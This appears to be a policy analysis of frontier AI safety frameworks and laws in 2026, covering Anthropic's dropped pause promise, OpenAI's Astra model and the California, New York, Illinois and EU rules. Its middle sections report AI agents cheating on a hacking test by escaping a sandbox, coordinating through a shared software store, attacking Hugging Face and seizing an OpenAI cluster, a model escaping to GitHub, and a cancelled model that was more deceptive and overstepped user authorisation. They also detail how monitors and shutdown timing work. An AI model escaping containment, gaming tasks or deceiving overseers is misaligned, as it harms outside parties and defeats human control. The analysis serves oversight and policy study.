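Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the world, and a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits a high risk will not have the same effect. But they had never thought that Anthropic was likely to pause. They prefer that it drop the promise openly rather than stop and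 fall behind, or keep the promise and then use the escape clause. They also value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, although Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They suggest that it could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, which would have cost little.

The effect on other companies may be the larger worry. Many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use its decision to justify weakening their own promises without adding any reports or goals. Chris Painter of METR worries instead that without fixed tripwires, the danger could rise slowly without setting off an alarm. Karnofsky replies that no company was going to stop on its own anyway, and that regulators are better off knowing this. That is a fair reply to anyone who was counting on voluntary pauses. But he also says that lawmakers most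 readily require what companies already do, and after February 2026 no lawmaker could point to Anthropic's general promise to pause as an existing practice.

### A pause without a promise

Anthropic's position changed again within the year. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so that work on the risks could keep up. He asked democratic governments and industry to control the pace together. This partly answers a criticism by Williams and Freund, who had argued that a company facing a collective problem should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone.

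On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already begun to slow down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can catch up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it has also delayed training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents such steps as a voluntary start on laws he wants, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then develop it first, but says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

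This is close in substance to what Anthropic promised in 2023 and withdrew in February. The company is holding back models because its safeguards have not kept up, and it is doing so during a race, despite its argument against pausing alone. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time, but until Anthropic does, it can resume releases when it chooses, and its competitors cannot plan around the pause as they could around a rule.

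Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would pause or significantly slow its development on its own because of a policy like this. The November decision does not clearly prove him wrong. Anthropic acted alone, but Amodei justified the decision with his views on the risks and on what laws should exist, and the policy no longer contained a general promise to pause. Whether the slowdown is significant depends on how long it lasts and how much business Anthropic gives up. Mowshowitz set a similar test in April, when he promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is a more direct test of Karnofsky's prediction, because OpenAI's framework still required safeguards at its highest threshold.

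## OpenAI's Astra model: what happened when the highest threshold was reached

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, OpenAI still had a similar one. It had promised to stop developing any model that reached the highest danger level in its framework until the company had worked out suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking.

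### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

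In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- With suitable tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and build working exploits of every severity.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

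Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also secure the model during development, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs sufficient safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

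OpenAI had not decided what the safeguards for the Critical level would be. The framework's only guideline for a model that reached that level in hacking was to "halt further development" until the company had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

The "then" part of the commitment was therefore unfinished, and OpenAI could end a halt by writing its own standard. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and doesn't have to wait for the group's advice. The company's board can reverse the decision, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

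OpenAI also had little time to finish it. In February 2026, the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and six months later it suspected that Astra was Critical.

### A break-in during testing

OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, before the company had publicly raised any concern about Astra. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

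The agents were taking a difficult hacking test in an environment that was meant to be sealed. Instead of solving their tasks, many looked for ways to cheat. They exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, left messages for one another in a shared software store, and attacked outside services in search of the answers. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to OpenAI, its customers' data was unaffected.

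Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

OpenAI missed several warnings. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such access that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the software store, and testing resumed.

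The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, 46 days after one of them first reached the internet and two weeks after the alert. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July, and announced the connection the next day.

OpenAI had better safeguards but was not using them on these tests. Its monitors, AI systems that read a model's written reasoning and check its actions, already covered much of its training and internal coding work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had left this model unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

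This reveals a problem with testing for capability thresholds. To measure how dangerous a model can be, testers remove its safeguards, and OpenAI's framework calls for a version that almost never refuses. Testing a hacking agent this way may cause the harm that the threshold is supposed to prevent, because the agent can take actions, while a model that answers questions about biology can at worst produce dangerous text.

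OpenAI had foreseen part of this, warning in its framework that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But at the High level, the requirements against misbehaviour applied to large-scale internal deployment, and a test may not count as deployment. Only the Critical level extended the full requirement for safeguards to all of development.

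It is also unclear whether the research model should have counted as Critical, though OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has placed at that level. The research model's agents found previously unknown flaws and attacked a real company without anyone directing them, which resembles the second condition. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a sufficiently hardened target, or that the agents succeeded only by pooling their work. But if pooling makes agents much more capable, testing one agent at a time will underestimate the danger of running many together.

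Another unreleased OpenAI model, built for long tasks, failed that month in ways the company's pre-release tests had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused internal access, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A release rule would not have applied in either case, because neither model had been released.

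### From the first doubts to release

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
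| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September | Released GPT-6 Astra with limits on its strongest hacking functions |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. This training is a large part of how agents learn to work for long periods, so pausing it slows progress in making them more capable.

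OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company had reached its conclusion the night before. Without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring all of its work as an agent. Constantin's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026) suggests that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

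The evidence published on 1 September was much clearer than Anthropic's evidence about biology. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI assembled another test from 20 serious flaws from June to August in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in this test and discovered two unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also found new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and built complete attacks from them.

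Testers can check whether an exploit works, so they can observe the dangerous ability itself, which they cannot do with a weapon. OpenAI still had to use its judgement, because its definition refers to "many" critical systems and its published examples involve only a few. It chose the more cautious interpretation.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI gave the advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to the vetted defenders in Daybreak Blue.

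### What the new monitoring costs and how fast it works

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the new monitoring system. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to larger AI systems, which examine the agent's reasoning and everything it has done so far. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computation used to run the model. On a fixed supply of chips, output would fall to

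1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%

of what it was, a loss of about a sixth. This is a substantial price for a company that is short of computing power, and OpenAI pays it for as long as the monitors run.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The whole process could take an hour, which would have been fast enough in July, when the agents needed days to get from the software store to Hugging Face, but a more capable agent might do its damage within that hour.

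OpenAI has since automated part of the response. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in a November statement that training is offline and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet. Research systems must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. Where a person still has to give that order, the decision is likely to take much longer than the shutdown.

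### Which safeguards OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's framework lists many possible safeguards as illustrations for the High level. For the Critical level, it requires the company to have sufficient safeguards but doesn't name any.

| Measure | In the April 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during development | Compulsory at Critical, but with no details | Wrote stricter security rules after the break-in |
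| Halt in development | Compulsory at Critical until standards exist | Paused some training for two weeks and some Astra work for longer |
| Monitoring of an agent's reasoning and actions | One possible safeguard | Required it for training and tests with tools at Sol's level or above, and for all of Astra's work with tools |
| Isolation from the internet | One possible safeguard | Added layers so that one breach should not be enough to escape |
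| Access for trusted users | One possible safeguard | Limited the strongest hacking functions at release |
| Pause if staff cannot dismiss a severe alert in 30 minutes | No such rule | Added by 18 August |
| More evidence of good behaviour before the largest run | No such rule | Added by 18 August |

OpenAI had thought of most of the methods in advance, but it did not settle the details or commit to using the methods until the emergency. This preparation helped, because staff could extend working monitors within weeks, whereas inventing them might have taken many months. But in early July the framework did not specify which protections a Critical model would need.

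OpenAI also never completely stopped developing Astra. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted the large run four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. The company can argue that this was within its rules, because in August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and by September it had written stronger requirements. Anyone who took "halt further development" to mean stopping all work would have been surprised.

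OpenAI has not yet updated the framework itself. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, the company said it needed a broader approach and would revise the document. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, and says a framework to codify this is still in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's practices from research to release.

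OpenAI appears to have released its first Critical model without publishing the update to its Preparedness Framework that it had expected to make beforehand. This matters because rules described in a series of announcements are easier to change unnoticed than rules in a single versioned document.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. The company cancelled the release in late September. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within what a user had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done.

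Neither result concerns a new dangerous ability, so a capability threshold did not directly stop this release, though it may have contributed. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a High or Critical model's own misbehaviour, and lists reliable obedience and an absence of deception as ways to meet that requirement. If GPT-6.1 was at least as good at hacking as GPT-6, a decline in its honesty would have weakened the case for releasing it.

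But the framework sets no minimum score for release on either evaluation. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) likewise describes the problem as a failure to meet safety standards. The decision is therefore best understood as a separate judgement about the model's conduct, which mattered more because the Astra models were so capable.

OpenAI could turn judgements of this kind into a commitment by promising never to release a model that behaves worse than its predecessor on a stated set of tests. Outsiders could check whether the company kept this promise if it published the results. But developers might train their models to do well on those particular tests, and a model could do so while behaving worse elsewhere.

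GPT-6.1 also shows that good behaviour in one version does not guarantee it in the next. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far. In simulated tests based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Less than a month later, GPT-6.1, Astra's planned successor, failed on a closely related quality.

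GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, so the cancellation left OpenAI without its next Astra model for two months at most. Even a delay that short is a real disadvantage in a close race, and OpenAI accepted it without any public sign that an accident had forced it to.

### Did the commitment work?

There is a good case that OpenAI's framework worked. OpenAI had described the danger years before any model could pose it, tested for it, and told the public within a day of finding that a model might now pose it. It then restricted its most valuable unreleased model. It says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI did not invoke the framework's clause on competitors in its August and September statements on Astra.

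The definition was also useful because the framework had already settled whether hacking ability was a reason for the company to slow down, so staff did not have to start by arguing about it.

Yet before the threshold had any effect, agents escaped, attacked another company and took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure while OpenAI was testing models it had not rated Critical. These events show that OpenAI's internal controls were too weak for models below the threshold, and a Critical model would have been harder to contain. They do not show that the threshold was in the wrong place, because the harm was far below OpenAI's definition of severe.

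OpenAI was lucky that the less capable research model escaped first. OpenAI was already training Astra in July, and without that earlier escape, it might have run Astra's hacking tests in an environment with the same flaws and without the same monitoring. The framework specified which ability to test for but did not ensure that the testing was safe.

OpenAI also decided for itself that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the new safeguards were sufficient. The first decision is easier to trust because it brought delays and restrictions, although calling a model the most capable hacker yet also advertises it. The second decision allowed the company to release the model, and there is no agreed measure for "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient 25 days after it first expressed doubts in public.

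Outside testing firms contributed evidence by trying to jailbreak Astra, and METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the July incident. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June, when staff could have prevented it. An outside reviewer with authority over the release would have decided which dates to cover.

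The commitment seems to have worked much better as a warning and a reason to act than as a limit. It got OpenAI to take Astra's ability seriously before release, but it did not specify how much protection was enough or give anyone else the power to contest the company's decision.

### Karnofsky's prediction

Karnofsky had predicted that no policy like this would make a company unilaterally pause or significantly slow down. OpenAI did slow down, so whether he was wrong depends on how much it slowed and whether the policy was the reason.

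OpenAI links the largest stoppages to the incident. Right after discovering its agents' part in the break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then let the work resume piece by piece. According to its September account, the two-week training pause also followed the incident and was meant to strengthen the training infrastructure. A company whose models had just attacked another business would have had strong reasons to take these steps even without a framework.

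The threshold is a more plausible cause of what OpenAI did from 7 August. OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, applied its strictest security rules to the model, and kept a significant amount of Astra work on hold until that work met the rules. It also delayed the release and restricted the hacking functions. But the incident had already made such measures easier to justify, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a hacking threshold, which suggests that OpenAI might have restricted Astra's release without one too.

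OpenAI attributes the hold on its largest training run to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. If the hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the break-in, it lasted 39 days. Smaller runs continued for part of that time. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the main models was about 4% of a year.

This is some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction. OpenAI acted alone, during a race, and partly because of a written threshold, which is more than it suggested would happen. But one can credit only weeks of the delay to the threshold alone, and it is hard to say with confidence that this was a significant slowdown.

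Karnofsky worried most about safeguards that a company could not build in time, such as protection against state-backed hackers. Astra also did not raise this problem, because OpenAI had left its Critical standard blank and could write one that it was able to meet within weeks. This fits Karnofsky's view that a company finds it easier to admit crossing a threshold when the consequences are bearable. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a valuable model for many months, without an accident to push it, because it has not met a standard it wrote years earlier.

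## What the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require

OpenAI decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough, and Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to withdraw its promise to pause. Karnofsky expected regulation to replace voluntary promises because he thought companies would not keep them when large commercial opportunities were at stake. Three American states and the European Union now have rules that require the largest developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks and then follow what they wrote. None of these rules sets its own capability threshold.

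### Three state laws and a European code

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, and as milder than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the year before. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews them before a release.

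New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which adds a yearly audit.

The EU's AI Act legally obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta refused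 to sign, citing "legal uncertainties". Meta still has to comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
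| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company | The company, which must include at least one its model has not reached |
| Must the company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes |
| How it can change the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The same | The same | Record what changed and why, and give regulators the full text within five business days |
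| Yearly compliance audit by outsiders | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No, but outside evaluators get access to models |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit a year later | Duties under the Act since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

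The state laws also require a developer to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and to report regularly to the state on risks from models it uses internally. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, whereas a developer that misdescribed its testing before these laws risked little more than embarrassment.

### A company can rewrite the rule it must follow

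The state laws make a company's promises legally binding but let the company decide what to promise. A developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can remove it from the framework, publish a justification that no official has to accept, and comply with what remains. Eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It explained the change publicly, which is all the law requires of a company that weakens its framework.

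SB 53's timing rule is also loose. Read literally, it lets a company change its framework, release a model under the new version, and publish the change and the reasons for it up to 30 days after the change. People who might have objected to a weaker rule would then learn of it only after the model was in use.

Even the penalty for openly breaking a framework is small next to the cost of a pause. Suppose that a company has a yearly revenue of $10 billion and that a new model would bring in another $5 million a day. California's maximum for one violation equals

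1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 days,

or about five hours of the new model's sales. The European maximum of 3% would be $300 million, or 60 days of sales. Several violations would add up, and a company found to have broken the law would suffer in other ways, but no developer would hold back a valuable model for months because of a $1 million fine.

Making frameworks binding may also make them vaguer, because companies' lawyers will notice that specific promises are easier to enforce. A company that promises to stop training at a stated test score can be fined if it carries on, while it is nearly impossible to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate measures".

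The states can reasonably answer that they were not trying to regulate safety directly. California's legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", and a published change gives journalists, customers and later lawmakers something to react to. Zhu could compare versions of the frameworks only because companies had published them. SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks, so a company can no longer abandon its framework quietly. New York also created an office that can add reporting requirements without a new law, although it doesn't seem to have the power to tell companies where to set their thresholds.

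A legislature could narrow the gap without writing thresholds itself, for example by holding any model already in training to the framework that applied when training began. The company could still correct a bad rule for its next model, but could not drop a safeguard just as it became inconvenient. The drawback is that companies would promise less to begin with.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

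The EU code goes further than the state laws by including an if-then commitment that can require signatories to pause. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again.

The code also addresses several failures from the earlier cases. A signatory must estimate when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and must describe in advance which safeguards each tier would need. Its judgement must include a safety margin in case testing fails to bring out a model's full abilities, the model improves after testing, or people get around the safeguards. OpenAI's blank standard for Critical models would have been hard to reconcile with the rule on describing safeguards, although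 the code requires only a "high-level description".

But the signatory writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether they are met. The code requires measurable tiers, yet it lets a company describe the risk itself in words, such as an "unlikely" event with "high" impact. Two companies could use those words for very different dangers. The signatory also doesn't need official approval before releasing a model. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind.

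Unlike the American laws, EU law lets the AI Office then disagree with the developer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, impose fines, and have a model restricted or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient 30 days after these powers began. If OpenAI offered the model in the EU, the Office could have examined the evidence and required more safeguards.

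It is unclear how often the Commission will contest a company's technical judgement. It calls discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions fail. Contesting a judgement also requires staff who can run the tests, and they would face the same saturated benchmarks and small trials as everyone else. Still, a second assessment by a body with no product to sell is useful, particularly where five convenient judgement calls could bring an estimate below the threshold.

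The code also makes frameworks harder to revise. A framework must stay "at least state-of-the-art", so a signatory would have trouble defending a change that left it well behind its competitors. This protects against one company weakening its rules, but perhaps not against all of them doing so together.

### The documents written for regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic now each publish two frameworks, one voluntary and one for legal compliance. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers hacking, which its voluntary scaling policy does not. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework under California law and the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU.

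OpenAI's compliance document sorts models into three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. The top hacking tier is almost identical to the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but the compliance document omits the framework's instruction to halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards. It does commit OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, though OpenAI judges what is acceptable. OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached a tier, partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

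California therefore probably cannot enforce the promise to halt. SB 53 penalises a company that fails to follow "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has named a different document from the one containing the promise as that framework. A prosecutor might argue that the two documents should be read together, since OpenAI writes that both describe its practices. The ban on misleading statements might also help a prosecutor, because it covers any claim a developer makes about managing catastrophic risk. But a company does not mislead anyone if it breaks a voluntary promise and admits doing so.

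The compliance document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, though it covers internal models "in some cases" for the risk that they get around oversight. The research model behind the Hugging Face break-in was internal and being tested, so it is unclear how much of the document applied to it. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and it has no tiers for harmful manipulation because it is still working out how to assess that risk.

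Keeping two documents has an advantage. If breaking any ambitious promise carried a legal penalty, OpenAI's lawyers might have deleted the promise to halt, and that promise seems to have had some effect on how the company handled Astra. But readers can easily mistake the stronger document for the binding one.

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, measured how much the companies had committed to in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers recorded the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

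Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from not doing things that at least one competitor already does.

| Area | Median | Best practice of any company, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
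| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which companies can improve without scientific progress. Yet the median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks that weren't already listed.

No company scored as high as 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, which matters for enforcement. If a framework allowed at most a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, anyone could see that raising the limit to one in 1,000 made it ten times weaker. But when a framework rules out "severe" harm, the company can change what it means by the word without editing the document. The researchers also found that many companies say only that they "may consider" a pause, and that several measure their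 risk against competitors, so their standards could all fall together.

The scores warrant some caution because scoring involved judgement and the researchers graded what companies wrote down, while companies may do more or less than that in practice. Aviation and nuclear power also had decades of accidents to learn from. But a court would have to apply the written text, so a low score is more worrying now that these documents have legal force than it was when they were voluntary.

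### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 was about wording of this kind. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not putting in place the safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour that the company's Preparedness Framework required at that level.

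OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were needed only when a model combined High hacking ability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe this model had shown. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The concession weakens OpenAI's defence but does not prove the allegation. OpenAI deserves little sympathy for benefiting from ambiguity in a rule it wrote itself, and it could have clarified the text before the release instead of afterwards. But a court would hesitate to fine a company for a plausible reading of its own document. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework, so the case would have tested how strictly judges read these promises.

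No public enforcement action appears to have followed the Midas Project's complaint. Only California's attorney general can sue, so the group could not take the question to court itself. The same complaint would be harder to make today, because in the compliance document it published three months later, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and does not repeat the disputed requirement.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

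A watchdog that reads only public documents can show that a promise looks broken, but rarely what happened inside the company. The Illinois audit is meant to help. The version of the law the state Senate passed gives auditors everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed law requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

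The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the state receives the redacted report. More importantly, the auditor checks only whether the company complied with its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass every year. An audit could still settle questions like the one the Midas Project raised, and the auditor must describe any material deviation and the company's reasons for it.

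Companies have meanwhile voluntarily given some outsiders access, as Anthropic did when it shared private data with METR. The value of such access depends partly on who controls publication. Anthropic had the right to block publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 evidence. Giving evaluators lasting access, without a company veto over what they publish, would be a clear improvement.

The scope of an evaluator's work matters just as much. OpenAI's request to METR and Redwood Research covered one week in July and left out the warnings of May and June. An evaluator free to follow the evidence to earlier dates could have examined the decisions that let the tests continue.

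Even evaluators who worked inside a company all year would lack the powers of bank examiners, who work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can only publish what it finds, and a company could presumably end a voluntary arrangement that became uncomfortable. Embedded evaluators would still probably learn more than a yearly auditor, because they could watch decisions as people made them.

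### What law and audits could repair

Outside checks would help most with biased judgement and with promises that a company quietly fails to keep. An auditor with access to Anthropic's survey of its researchers could have asked why the company followed up only with those who gave worrying answers. An inspector at OpenAI could have asked why the 27 June alert did not stop the test. Someone who is allowed to ask and has no stake in the answer could raise both questions without any advance in the science.

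The reporting rules would help less than their short deadlines suggest, because they define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. California gives developers 15 days to report one, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so it probably would not qualify, and Canberra might have waited just as long for notice. Theft of model weights also counts only if it leads to death or injury, and by then a warning is of little use to defenders. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring come closer to qualifying, because the laws cover models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. But the behaviour must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the company is the first to judge whether it does.

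The state laws correct one flaw in the companies' thresholds. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public, but not information available only from another AI model. A developer therefore can't use a competitor's dangerous model to argue that its own adds nothing. The EU code is more lenient on security, since it exempts a model from the security requirements if anyone can download a more capable one.

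No law can supply a test that shows whether a novice could make a weapon, or a safeguard that stops every jailbreak. The EU code requires safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which obliges companies to solve the problem but doesn't solve it. A regulator could block a release until the evidence improved. That would be a real constraint, but it would also hold back models that may be harmless. The three states have left the decision about whether to hold back a model entirely to the companies, and the EU has so far preferred to discuss it with them. These laws also can't do much about developers beyond their reach, whose open models arrive a few months later.
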